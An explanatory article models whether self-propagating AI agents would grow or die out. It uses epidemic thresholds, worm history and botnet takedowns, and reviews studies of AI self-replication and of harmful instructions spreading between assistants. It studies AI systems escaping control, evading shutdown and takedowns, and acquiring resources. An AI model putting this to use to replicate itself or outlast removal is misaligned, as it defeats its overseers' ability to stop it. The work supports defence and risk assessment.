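# Resource limits and takedown history as bounds on self-propagating AI agents

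## What does it take for an AI agent to spread by itself, and what could stop it?

A self-propagating AI agent is an AI system that makes working copies of itself on other machines without a person directing each copy. AI safety researchers have treated this ability as a warning sign since 2023. People usually stop a misbehaving program by switching off the computer it runs on, but this works badly once the program runs in many places that nobody has a list of. Still, each copy takes up somebody's computer and lasts only until somebody removes it, so a population of these agents can die out even if every member is able to copy itself. Whether it grows or dies out depends partly on things that people have measured for years in other settings, such as how fast owners clean infected machines and how much money stolen computing power brings in.

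### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text and generates more text. An AI agent is a language model plus software that carries out what the model generates. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software acts on it with whatever tools are available, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input before the loop starts again. In the report, "plans" means that the system produces output people would associate with planning if a human had written it, and doesn't imply human-like understanding or intent. The same applies to words like "adapts", which are hard to avoid on this subject.

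The resources a copy needs depend on its weights and on inference. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Developers commonly store each number in two bytes, so a model with 9 billion of them (small by current standards) fills about 18 gigabytes, and one with 500 billion fills a terabyte. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. It takes memory to hold the weights and processing power to do arithmetic on them for every fragment of text, whereas ordinary malicious software needs very little of either.

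The rest of the agent is its instructions and its notes on earlier work, which are text files small enough to attach to an email. An agent can therefore "copy itself" in two senses. A weight-carrying agent copies or downloads its own model and runs it on each new machine. A file-only agent copies just the text files and keeps using a model that someone else runs.

### Worms and botnets

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to others without anyone having to click or install anything. A botnet is a network of infected machines that one operator controls, usually through a server that sends them commands. Some criminals have used worms to build botnets, while others have built them by tricking people into opening attachments, with no self-copying program involved.

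According to Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, infecting anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. The best-known late example, WannaCry in 2017, did about $1 billion in damage by Halstead and Righetti's estimate. It had no trouble copying itself, but it stopped after seven hours because its code happened to contain a kill switch.

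### Three cases, and who can end each one

"Self-propagating AI agent" covers at least three situations, and they differ most in who is able to pull the plug.

**A weight-carrying agent on machines it has no right to use** is the AI version of a worm. It needs a way into each machine, enough memory and processing power there to run the model, and enough time for the weights to arrive and the copy to start work before the owner notices. It doesn't need money. The owner of each machine can remove it, as can the manufacturer, by issuing a software update, and, to a degree, the internet provider, by cutting the connection. If the agent fetches its weights from a public download site, the site's operator can withdraw the file. None of them can stop all the copies at once. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the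 AI company Anthropic, worry most that an agent spread over household devices would have no central point to shut off.

Security experts who spoke to the press have been less worried because of the models' size. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, they point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, thinks it is infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to self-replicate because of the resources it would need.

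These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Watkins has the largest models in mind, while Zhou and Freeman are writing about models with 30 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file) or fewer, on hardware like smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. The size argument applies less strongly to these small models, if at all, but they are also less capable. Zhou and Freeman found that they can already do many of the individual steps of replication but still make mistakes when they have to combine them. They expect small models to close that gap around the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate. Until then, the shortage of suitable hardware and the shortage of skill are to some extent the same constraint, since any model small enough to run almost anywhere still makes these mistakes. They also expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling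 time of days, which leaves time for a response if anyone is in a position to make one.

**A weight-carrying agent on rented machines.** The agent, or a person helping it, pays a cloud company for computers that can run the model. This requires no break-in, but the agent needs an account and enough money to keep paying for as long as the copy runs. The hosting company can close the account, and a bank, card network or cryptocurrency exchange can cut off the payments. Many of these firms verify clients' identities before serving them (know-your-customer checks). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, lists identity verification among the barriers that agents had not yet overcome in tests.

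The owner of an infected computer may notice that it has slowed down and want it back. A hosting company that rents a server to an agent has no such complaint as long as the agent pays on time, so removal depends on the company having another reason to investigate, such as an abuse report or a police request. Companies vary widely in their willingness to act, and some, known as bulletproof hosts, make a business of ignoring abuse reports.

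A **file-only agent** needs the fewest resources of the three cases. Any cheap server can run its software, and copying takes seconds. But every step of its loop calls a model on another company's computers, so it needs access to that company's service for as long as it exists. The AI company can close the account, which stops every copy that shares it. This is the nearest thing to an off switch in any of the three cases. The hosting company can also act. The later section on cloud hosts and AI companies covers how much closing accounts helps when an agent can change suppliers.

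### Where the concern came from

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) for a cluster of abilities: acquiring resources, making copies of oneself, and adapting to novel challenges "in the wild". The researchers, who worked at ARC Evals, a nonprofit since renamed METR, singled out these abilities because once a system has them, limiting what else it can do may become much harder. They tested four simple agents on 12 tasks and found that the agents could complete only the easiest. ARC Evals presented the work as a pilot study for the tests that safe development would require. The nonprofit already had public partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their systems, which probably helps explain how quickly companies adopted the idea in their policies.

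The original tasks didn't separate the three cases. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that one task was to write a language model agent using OpenAI's programming interface. Such an agent is file-only, and OpenAI could end it by closing an account. Anthropic, by contrast, defined the threat by whether a model could make meaningful progress at accumulating resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving without human intervention to stop it, which sounds much more like an agent on stolen machines.

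*RepliBench*, a later set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, breaks replication down more carefully into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. Persistence matters most for the growth of a population, and the 2023 definition had left it implicit.

Self-replication seems to have become less prominent in company safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers set out which abilities would trigger stricter precautions. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* reports that Anthropic made it a trigger for ASL-3, a tier of tighter safeguards, in 2023, downgraded it to a checkpoint in late 2024, and dropped it from the policy in February 2026. It also reports that OpenAI reclassified self-replication as a research topic. The article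 is a secondhand and rather polemical source. It complains that the safeguards were loosened just as capabilities increased, but the order of events doesn't establish why either company made the change. Interest in the subject also continued. Anthropic published Zhou and Freeman's experiments eight months after it had supposedly dropped the threshold, and Reid and colleagues include agent populations that replicate among the failures they examine.

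### Copying once is not the same as growing

Grey and Segerie write that once an AI system can replicate reliably, measures like monitoring calls to the model or shutting down servers stop working. In their account, copies that evade detection better or earn money more efficiently then outcompete the rest, until humans can no longer restore oversight.

This argument has two gaps. First, monitoring calls to the model is useless against a weight-carrying agent, which makes no such calls, but close to ideal against a file-only agent, so the claim holds only for some agents. The second and larger gap is that an agent that can replicate reliably does not necessarily spread. Suppose that a copy survives ten days on average and produces a new working copy every twenty days. Even if every copy is excellent at replication, the population halves with each generation, and a thousand copies fall to about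 one after ten generations. If removal took forty days instead, the population of the same agent would double each generation. The average number of new working copies that one copy produces before someone removes it corresponds to what epidemiologists call the reproduction number, R. The epidemic threshold is R = 1, and below it a spreading population dies out.

Selection can't rescue a shrinking population at the outset, because better variants take time to arise and the population may die out before producing one.

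Tests of AI models provide little information about R because they measure what a model can do but not how defenders respond. The UK institute AISI cautions that a model that passed every component task in *RepliBench* might still fail to replicate from end to end. Even an end-to-end success would not show how long a copy would survive, which depends on how attentive the owners of machines are and how quickly hosting companies answer complaints. Laboratory experiments on a model can't determine either.

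### Why the comparison is with botnets and cryptojacking

Botnets may be a better guide than famous worms to how an AI agent could spread and be stopped. The worms that Halstead and Righetti study encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, so they do their harm soon after arrival, and the attacker hardly cares if the owner then throws the machine away. An AI agent gets nothing from a machine that it can't keep using. A botnet's operator likewise needs infected computers to stay infected, sometimes for years. Botnets also provide evidence about takedowns, because police, courts and companies have repeatedly tried to dismantle them, and researchers have counted how many machines were left.

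Cryptojacking, the use of other people's computers without permission to mine cryptocurrency, is an even closer parallel in one way, because the thief takes processing power, which a weight-carrying agent would also seek. Heavy processor use slows a machine down and raises its owner's electricity bill, so a miner and an agent risk discovery for similar reasons. Mining income also gives a rough idea of what a hijacked computer is worth to someone who can use it only for computation.

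Neither comparison is exact. Ordinary malware is tiny and runs on almost anything, while an AI agent that carries its weights is larger and runs on fewer machines, so the historical record may overstate the agent's chances. The most important difference, however, favours the agent, because it can change its behaviour when something blocks it. Conventional malware does what its author wrote and fails every time it meets a device or defence the author didn't foresee. Zhou and Freeman stress that a self-replicating model, unlike other malware, could work out unfamiliar devices on its own. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes, for a general audience, a prototype that also learns as it spreads.

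The botnet takedown record already includes some of the effect of a thinking adversary, because botnets have human operators who rewrite their code after a setback and rent new servers when they lose the old ones. These operators adapt more slowly than an AI agent would, and from a single place. Each copy of an agent could in principle adapt on the spot, with no operator for the police to arrest.

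## What is an epidemic threshold, and does software have one?

Epidemiologists use the threshold R = 1 to calculate how much vaccination or treatment is needed to eliminate a disease, and computer scientists have applied the same mathematics to malicious software since 1991. The calculation needs a rate of copying and a rate of removal, and it depends very little on what is spreading.

### Copying against removal

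Suppose one copy makes an average of b new working copies a day and lasts an average of L days before somebody removes it. Over its lifetime, it then makes R = bL new copies on average.

A population of N copies makes bN new copies a day. If old and new copies are equally likely to disappear, N/L of them disappear each day, so the population changes by N(b − 1/L) a day. It grows when b is larger than 1/L, which is the same condition as R > 1, and it then doubles every ln 2 / (b − 1/L) days (ln 2 is about 0.693).

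Suppose that a population would double every three days if nobody removed anything. Then b is 0.693/3, or 0.231, and the population shrinks only if removal exceeds about 23% a day, which means a mean lifetime under 4.3 days. (The 23% is a continuous rate. It applies to a remainder that shrinks through the day, so at the threshold about 21% of the copies running on Monday morning would be gone by Tuesday morning.)

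| Mean lifetime of a copy | R | What the population does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.46 | halves every 2.6 days |
| 4 days | 0.92 | halves every 37 days |
| 4.3 days | 1 | stays level |
| 5 days | 1.16 | doubles every 22 days |
| 8.7 days | 2 | doubles every 6 days |
| 30 days | 6.9 | doubles every 3.5 days |

Effort spent on removal produces very uneven results. Cutting the mean lifetime from 30 days to under nine only slows the doubling time from 3.5 days to six, so an observer could easily conclude that removal wasn't working. A further cut of slightly more than half ends the outbreak.

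R also doesn't measure speed. A population with R = 2 doubles each generation whether a generation takes a week or ten seconds, and that difference matters more than R to anyone trying to stop it.

### Luck in the first few copies

These formulas describe averages, which are a poor guide to a population of one. The next thing that happens to a single copy is either that it makes another or that somebody removes it. With constant rates, copying comes first with probability R/(R + 1) and removal with probability 1/(R + 1). Call q the probability that the copy's whole line of descendants eventually dies out. If removal comes first, the line has ended. If copying comes first, there are two copies and both their lines have to end, which has probability q². So

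q = 1/(R + 1) + q² × R/(R + 1).

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = 1/R, and the second applies above the threshold. At R = 1.5, a single copy has a 67% chance of leaving no lasting population, even though each copy makes 1.5 new ones on average. If n copies have independent fates, the chance that every line ends is (1/R)^n, which is 1.7% for ten copies at the same R.

Luck helps defenders only while there are very few copies, and only if first copies are rare. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent of unsafe behaviour passing between agents, separates how often a first case arises from how many others it then affects. Making first cases ten times rarer doesn't change R. It gives the agent a tenth as many chances to start an epidemic, but at R = 1.5 each chance still succeeds one time in three.

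Chance affects the timing of an outbreak as well as its survival. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated the same worm 100 times. After four hours it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but a defender would have had to plan for 80% to be 95% sure of covering the outcome. The outcomes varied because later spread multiplies the effect of a few lucky infections in the first minutes.

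### Removing most copies at once

A takedown removes many copies in a day and then stops, so a constant removal rate describes it badly. Whether the population shrinks depends on how much it grows between takedowns and what fraction each takedown removes. If it grows tenfold between takedowns and each one removes 95%, the population halves every round (10 × 0.05 = 0.5). If each one removes 85%, the population grows by half every round (10 × 0.15 = 1.5). With tenfold growth, each takedown has to remove 90% of the copies just to keep the population level.

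The population that doubles every three days grows tenfold in about ten days. Removing 90% of it every ten days averages the same 23% a day as before, so the threshold is unchanged even though the removals come in batches. If takedowns came every five days, removing 68% each time would be enough to offset growth.

A single takedown changes neither b nor L for the surviving copies. Removing 95% of this population once sets it back 13 days. A takedown can still eliminate the population if it leaves so few copies that they die out by chance, but with R = 1.5 and five survivors, the probability of extinction is only 13%.

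### When some machines have more connections than others

So far, the assumption has been that every copy can reach every machine equally well. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM dropped that assumption in 1991 and modelled computer viruses on random networks, where each machine can infect only those it is linked to. Moore and colleagues summarise the result as showing that even limited defences work as long as the infection rate stays below a critical value.

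Some evidence suggests that the threshold model described real viruses. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), which continued the IBM work, statistically analysed virus incidents in a large, stable group of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, and the paper's explanation is that many were below the threshold. Those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which is consistent with people mostly swapping software within a small circle. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) adds that central reporting and response within an organisation was a very effective defence. A virus's absence from real incidents is only indirect evidence that it was below the threshold, because a virus with R above 1 can still die out by chance while there are only a few copies.

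In 2001, the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani reported in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* that scale-free networks have no epidemic threshold, so an infection can persist however slowly it spreads. In such a network, most members have few connections and a handful have an enormous number, which is roughly how the internet is wired. The highly connected machines catch the infection early, pass it to many others, and catch it again after a clean-up. Their longer paper, *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, shows that the ordinary threshold returns when very highly connected machines are rare enough.

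*Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* points out that without a threshold, a slowly spreading infection persists but reaches only an exponentially small share of the network. This would explain why many computer viruses lingered for years at very low levels, and it doesn't require assuming that their spreading rates were just above a threshold. The explanation partly competes with IBM's, but a threshold better explains why most known viruses never turned up anywhere, while a scale-free network better explains why the survivors stayed rare without vanishing.

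Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues covered both cases with one condition in 2003. It uses the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix (a table of which machines connect to which), a single number that measures how well the whole network carries an infection. The infection dies out if the infection rate per link, divided by the removal rate, is below 1 over that eigenvalue. If every machine has k neighbours, the eigenvalue is k and the condition reduces to R < 1. If one machine is linked to 10,000 others that have no further links, the eigenvalue is 100 even though the average machine has about two connections, so the threshold is about fifty times lower than the average would suggest. In a scale-free network the eigenvalue grows with the size of the network, so the threshold in any real, finite one is very low but not zero. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues later extended the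 condition to any network and more than 25 standard models of spread.

How much of this applies to an AI agent depends on how it finds new machines. The network results matter most for anything that spreads through existing relationships, such as email, shared documents or trusted logins, because those networks have hubs. A program that tries internet addresses at random can reach any vulnerable machine from any other, so hubs give it no advantage. An agent that spreads by renting servers has no network neighbours.

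### Code Red, Slammer and the twenty-minute limit

Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web server software, spread in July 2001 by trying random addresses. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with a peak of 2,000 new ones a minute. The early growth fits a rate of 1.6 new infections per infected machine per hour. At that rate one machine infects another about every 37 minutes and the total doubles every 26. (The 37 minutes often appears as the doubling time itself, which seems to be a slip.)

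If an infected machine had stayed infected for only one day, R would have been 1.6 × 24, or about 38. Defenders relying on patching alone would have had to patch 97% of the vulnerable machines to bring R below 1. When a second outbreak came on 1 August, about a third of a sample of previously infected machines had been patched. The worm still infected some 275,000 machines that day, roughly a quarter fewer than in July. The July outbreak had ended because the worm's author programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, not because defenders stopped it.

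Slammer, in January 2003, spread even faster. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began to filter its traffic within the hour, which relieved the networks but didn't limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Early on, only the worm's own traffic slowed it. After about three minutes its copies were competing with each other for bandwidth, so each new copy added less to the spread than the last.

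Slammer was 376 bytes long. An 18-gigabyte model is about 48 million times larger, so an agent that carries its own weights would hit the same limit far sooner. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Slammer sent a full copy of itself to every address it tried, whereas an agent would need to send its weights only to machines it had already entered.

The *Internet Quarantine* simulations tested how quickly defenders would have had to respond to contain a worm. In one version, every other machine on the internet starts to ignore an infected machine a fixed time after its infection. With 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten infection attempts a second, the worm was held to 1% of those machines over a day only if that delay was under 20 minutes.

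That figure marks the threshold, R = 1. About one in 12,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belongs to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine making ten attempts a second takes 20 minutes on average to hit one. If it is blocked sooner than that, it infects, on average, fewer than one other machine.

A filter that recognises the worm's content allowed two hours to respond instead of 20 minutes, because the first sample is enough to block every copy. But both figures assume that the whole internet takes part. When Moore and colleagues had only the 100 largest networks filter, covering nearly all routes between vulnerable machines, a worm ten times as aggressive as Code Red still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines in a day, however quickly the filters came on. Filtering leaves infected machines running, so L is effectively unlimited and even a very small remaining b is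 enough for the worm to keep spreading.

Moore and colleagues concluded that worms had invalidated most of the earlier threshold work, because worms spread many orders of magnitude faster than viruses while people still clean machines at the same speed. Strictly speaking, the threshold still exists, and their own 20-minute figure is an example of it, but people could no longer respond fast enough to meet it.

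The deadline may be later for an AI agent. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator built on a small model to double over days. If doubling took three days, the deadline would be the 4.3 days worked out above, about 300 times as long as for the simulated Code Red. Whether owners clean their machines that quickly is an empirical question, and worms from the early 2000s are poor evidence because they finished spreading before anyone could react.

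### Models of spread among AI agents

Two studies from 2026 report values of R for AI systems. In both, a harmful instruction spreads between assistants that already exist and that other people pay for, so it needs no new hardware. The values therefore don't apply to an agent that has to find a machine for each copy, though they do show how R behaves in practice.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates people whose assistants read and write documents for one another. In 12 runs with 30 assistants each, an assistant infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others. This number, R, fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out, by which time the instruction had reached 60% to 100% of the assistants. Contact was the main limit on spread, since only 18% to 55% of the documents that uninfected assistants read carried the instruction. An assistant that read an affected document usually picked up the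 instruction (69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model).

The study also found that 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the busiest 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Chance may explain most of this apparent superspreading. Apart from the few at the start, every infected assistant caught the instruction from one other, so the average number of transmissions per infected assistant in a finished outbreak is slightly below one. With that average, the constant-rate model also predicts that slightly more than half infect nobody. But some of the concentration was real, since the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run.

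In one run of the simulation, a single document kept infecting readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections, either directly or through readers it had infected. Wiping an assistant's memory does little while such documents circulate, because the next one it reads can reinfect it. The L in R = bL therefore has to count how long the source stays available, which may be much longer than any one infection lasts.

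*AgentWorm* (2026) uses success rates measured in the laboratory to project spread among 40,000 assistants, each of which contacts five others per cycle. If owners clean 5% of infected assistants per cycle, R is between 21 and 32, and at least 95% of assistants end up infected. If they clean half per cycle, 37% to 58% are still infected in the long run. Cleaning half per cycle pushes the infection below the threshold only when each assistant contacts just one other per cycle.

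The paper concludes that more frequent cleaning can't contain the outbreak by itself, but its own equations show that it can if enough infected assistants are cleaned per cycle. The required share is about two thirds for the most resistant model tested and 81% for the least resistant. Cleaning that many could be routine if a cycle lasts a month, but unrealistic if it lasts an hour. The claim that any R above 1 guarantees an outbreak is also too strong, because the first few infections may die out by chance.

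*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), the work closest to this subject, models agents that gain access to computers and start more agents there. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ new agents on average, and a share μ of existing agents disappears in the time an attempt takes. If the agents work separately, the population grows when q exceeds μ/κ. This is the familiar threshold of R = 1, with R = κq/μ, and it doesn't depend on the size of the population.

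They then let the agents collaborate. All N agents work on one attempt, and each doubling of N cuts the chance of failure by a fixed proportion, so R now depends on N. In their illustration, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but would need 20% to replace its losses, so it shrinks, while a group of more than about 463 of the same agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

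If this is right, tests on a handful of agents are weak evidence of how a thousand would behave. Takedowns would also be far more effective than the earlier arithmetic suggests. In the simple model, a 95% takedown only delays the spread. With a critical size of 463, the same cut, from 5,000 agents to 250, would start a decline that continues without further takedowns.

However, the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of success approaches certainty as the group grows, which guarantees a critical size whenever successful attempts add more agents than the population loses. In their example, halving the parameter for how much collaboration helps raises the critical size from 463 to about 13,000, and doubling it lowers the critical size to 86. The evidence that larger groups do better comes mostly from other kinds of tasks, such as reproducing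 software, and the published OpenAI results they use for security-related tasks stop at 16 agents. They also hold the loss rate constant and treat computers as unlimited, though they acknowledge that a larger population might be easier to detect. If it is, R could rise with N and then fall, and the population would level off instead of growing without limit. The paper makes a good case for measuring the effect of group size, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing population is near a critical point.

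### Assumptions that an adaptive agent breaks

**Constant rates.** Slammer violated this assumption, but an agent that learns could violate it in the opposite direction, with b or L rising over time. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026), about software errors that pass from one AI agent's work to another's, warns that adaptation can change every factor in the probability of transmission. A rate fitted before an agent adapts may not hold afterwards.

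This makes an R just below the threshold risky. A single copy with R below 1 leads to 1/(1 − R) copies on average, counting itself, before its line ends. That is two copies at R = 0.5, ten at 0.9, and a hundred at 0.99. If every copy is another opportunity for something to change, the population at 0.99 gets fifty times as many opportunities as the one at 0.5, and it needs a much smaller increase in R to reach the threshold.

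Averages can also hide growth. Take b = 0.231 again, and suppose that 90% of copies last two days while the other 10% last 20. The mean lifetime is 3.8 days and R is 0.88, so the population dies out if each new copy lands in one group or the other at random. But if copies tend to land in the same sort of place as the copy that made them, the long-lived group has an R of 4.6 by itself and comes to dominate the population. Defenders would see the total fall for a few days and then rise.

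Raising 1/R to the power n assumes that copies are removed independently. Ten file-only agents that share one account with an AI company would all stop if the company closed it, so their chance of extinction is nearer to that of one copy than to 1.7%. A software update that closes off a type of device can likewise remove many copies at once. In these cases, the standard formula understates the chance of extinction and is too pessimistic for defenders.

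The two-hour deadline for content filters in *Internet Quarantine* holds only if all copies of a worm look alike. If a worm rewrites itself so thoroughly that every copy needs its own signature, filtering is no better than blocking machines one by one, and the deadline drops back to 20 minutes. The same would presumably apply to an agent whose copies behaved so differently that recognising one didn't help to recognise the next. Removals also stop being independent if surviving copies change what they do after others disappear, and the success rate of a first takedown then poorly predicts that of the second.

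**A fixed set of hosts.** Code Red could infect only one kind of server, through one flaw. Each machine that was infected or patched left fewer for it to find, which is why such outbreaks level off. In the standard model, R shrinks in proportion to the share of hosts still available, and permanent patches can eventually push it below 1 even if nobody cleans the infected machines. An agent able to work out unfamiliar devices would gain potential hosts as it learned, and a patch would close only one way into a machine. The agent's connections may also change, and *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) treats the containment of systems with changing connections as a separate problem. An agent on rented machines can have as many hosts as it can pay for, so L depends on its income as well as on whether anyone is looking for it.

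## What happens to a botnet when its control servers are taken down?

A takedown usually leaves every machine in the botnet infected. An infected machine looks up its control server's address, fetches commands from the server and runs them, and a takedown breaks that connection. Police or companies can seize the server, get a court order for its domain name (the address that machines look up), or persuade other networks to disconnect the server's hosting company. They often then point the domain name at their own computer, called a sinkhole. The infected machines connect to the sinkhole instead, so defenders can count them and warn their owners.

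Taking down a control server leaves the copies on infected machines in place, whereas the earlier arithmetic assumed that each takedown removes most of them. Malware that spreads by itself keeps spreading at the same rate without the server. If the operator does the spreading, new infections stop during the outage while owners keep cleaning their machines at the usual rate. If a machine stays infected for 30 days on average, an operator who regains control after two days still has 94% of the machines, while one who needs six weeks has about 25%.

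### Takedowns that missed part of the control system

In November 2008, other networks cut off McColo, a hosting company that carried almost nothing but malicious material, and spam fell by about two thirds. It returned to its usual level after the botnets' operators moved to other hosting companies. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) points out that an operator who keeps the domain name can direct it to a new server, and the infected machines follow. Seizing the domain names can fail too. In 2009, defenders seized those used by Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, but its operators bribed a domain registrar to give control back.

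Nadji and colleagues built a tool to check how much of a botnet's control system a takedown had reached. It starts from the domains that defenders seized and finds others that had pointed to the same servers in the preceding week. It then uses records from a large North American internet provider to compare how often machines looked up each group. Lookups are a proxy for the number of infected machines, which nobody can count directly. The table gives lookups as a multiple of lookups of the seized domains, so a figure well above 1 suggests that defenders missed part of the control system.

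| Takedown | Domains that known malware used | Domains with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Zeus, March 2012 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

The right-hand column probably overstates the gaps, because a malicious domain can share a server with a botnet without belonging to it. But the 3322.org takedown did badly on both measures. Microsoft took over the entire domain service to stop one botnet, Nitol, and blocked only the addresses it had identified as malicious. It kept the rest of the service running, so its infrastructure now supported the malicious domains it had missed. In the Zeus case, Microsoft also seems to have taken domains from another defender's sinkhole.

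New versions of Kelihos, which had sent about four billion spam messages a day, appeared soon after its takedown, possibly helped by a second way of receiving orders that the old version already contained. The takedown had looked successful because lookups to the seized domains stopped the same day. The tool examined only two weeks around each takedown, so it could measure how much of a botnet defenders had reached but not whether the botnet would stay down. Lemos (2013), in *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says*, reported that Kelihos, Zeus and Citadel had all come back.

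Nadji and colleagues examined 45 botnets active in April 2013 and concluded that seizing domains alone would probably disable 42 of them. Of those 42, 25 had no fallback and 17 had a fixed list of spare domains, which defenders could also seize. This is the study's most optimistic result, and it should be treated with caution because it comes from running the malware in a laboratory with its usual server blocked. That test shows how the software on infected machines behaves, but not how the operator would respond to a takedown.

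### Six weeks with fewer attacks

The most careful measurements of how long a takedown's effects last come from a related business, the sale of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working, and some websites sell them from a few dollars a month. Some sellers use botnets, while others bounce traffic off badly configured servers.

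On 14 December 2022, the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of these sites, about half of those then operating. A second wave on 5 May 2023 took 13 more domains. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) compared attack numbers before and after the seizures in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using four datasets. Some of these researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the sites beforehand.

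| Source of the weekly attack count | Before the first wave | After | Fall, allowing for season and trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy servers run from Cambridge | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot, another set of decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, a network security company | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| The attack sites' own claims | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

(The last column converts the study's regression coefficients to percentages. The first three rows count only the kinds of attack that these sites mostly use.)

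The fall in attacks lasted six weeks at most. Even that may overstate the police operation's effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, and Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. An operation in December 2018 seized only 15 domains, a third as many, and attacks recovered in about the same time, so seizing more domains does not seem to have made the fall last longer.

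Of the 48 sites, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most used an address very similar to the old one, but visits were 80–90% lower than before. The number of attacks still recovered: two sites that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves of takedowns, and new small sites made up for much of the loss.

The second wave had no clear effect. It hit 11 sites, nine of which the police had seized before, and all 11 returned. The median time between registering a new domain and having a working site fell from eight hours to two. Vu and colleagues suggest that the operators were better prepared, though the numbers are too small for a reliable test. Selection could also explain the result. The 23 sites whose operators gave up in December were already gone by May, so most of the operators hit by the second wave had already rebuilt once. A population of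 AI agents would be filtered in the same way if some were harder to remove than others, even if no individual copy learned anything.

Vu and colleagues still favour repeated seizures. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), their summary of the work, argues that each wave wastes the operators' time and makes the market feel less safe. One operator who left told customers that the income was too risky with more police action coming. The study also describes a cheaper campaign from 2018, in which British police spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning potential customers that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while those on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared shortly after the advertisements ended.

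These gains came from people deciding that something wasn't worth the trouble. The threat of prison wouldn't deter an AI agent, and an agent that runs on stolen computing power has no customers to lose when it changes address. An agent that sells a service to pay for its servers would be more vulnerable, since an 80% fall in visitors would cut its income even if it was back online the same day.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

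The Aisuru botnet infected devices such as routers and cameras and used them for DDoS attacks. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) put its size at one to four million machines. On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized domains and virtual servers belonging to Aisuru and three other botnets, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German police acted against the people running them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that the four botnets had together infected more than three million devices and that some of their attacks had reached a record of about 30 terabits a second.

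The takedown does not look like a simple success, because the largest attacks became about six times as common in the three months that followed. The internet company Cloudflare (2026) blocked 935 attacks of more than one terabit a second in the first half of the year, about 130 in the first quarter and 805 in the second. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, still nearly twice the figure from before the takedown. Cloudflare notes that this decline coincided with the law enforcement action, which is odd given that attacks rose in between. Attacks of all sizes on Cloudflare's network were running at about three times the previous year's level.

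Other events may explain the later fall better. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on 20 May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. A second operation, aimed at users of DDoS-for-hire sites, took down 53 domains and led to four arrests. SecurityBrief UK reports that attack traffic peaked in April and that Cloudflare thought the second operation might have contributed to the decline. Quarterly totals can't separate the effects of the seizures from those of the arrests.

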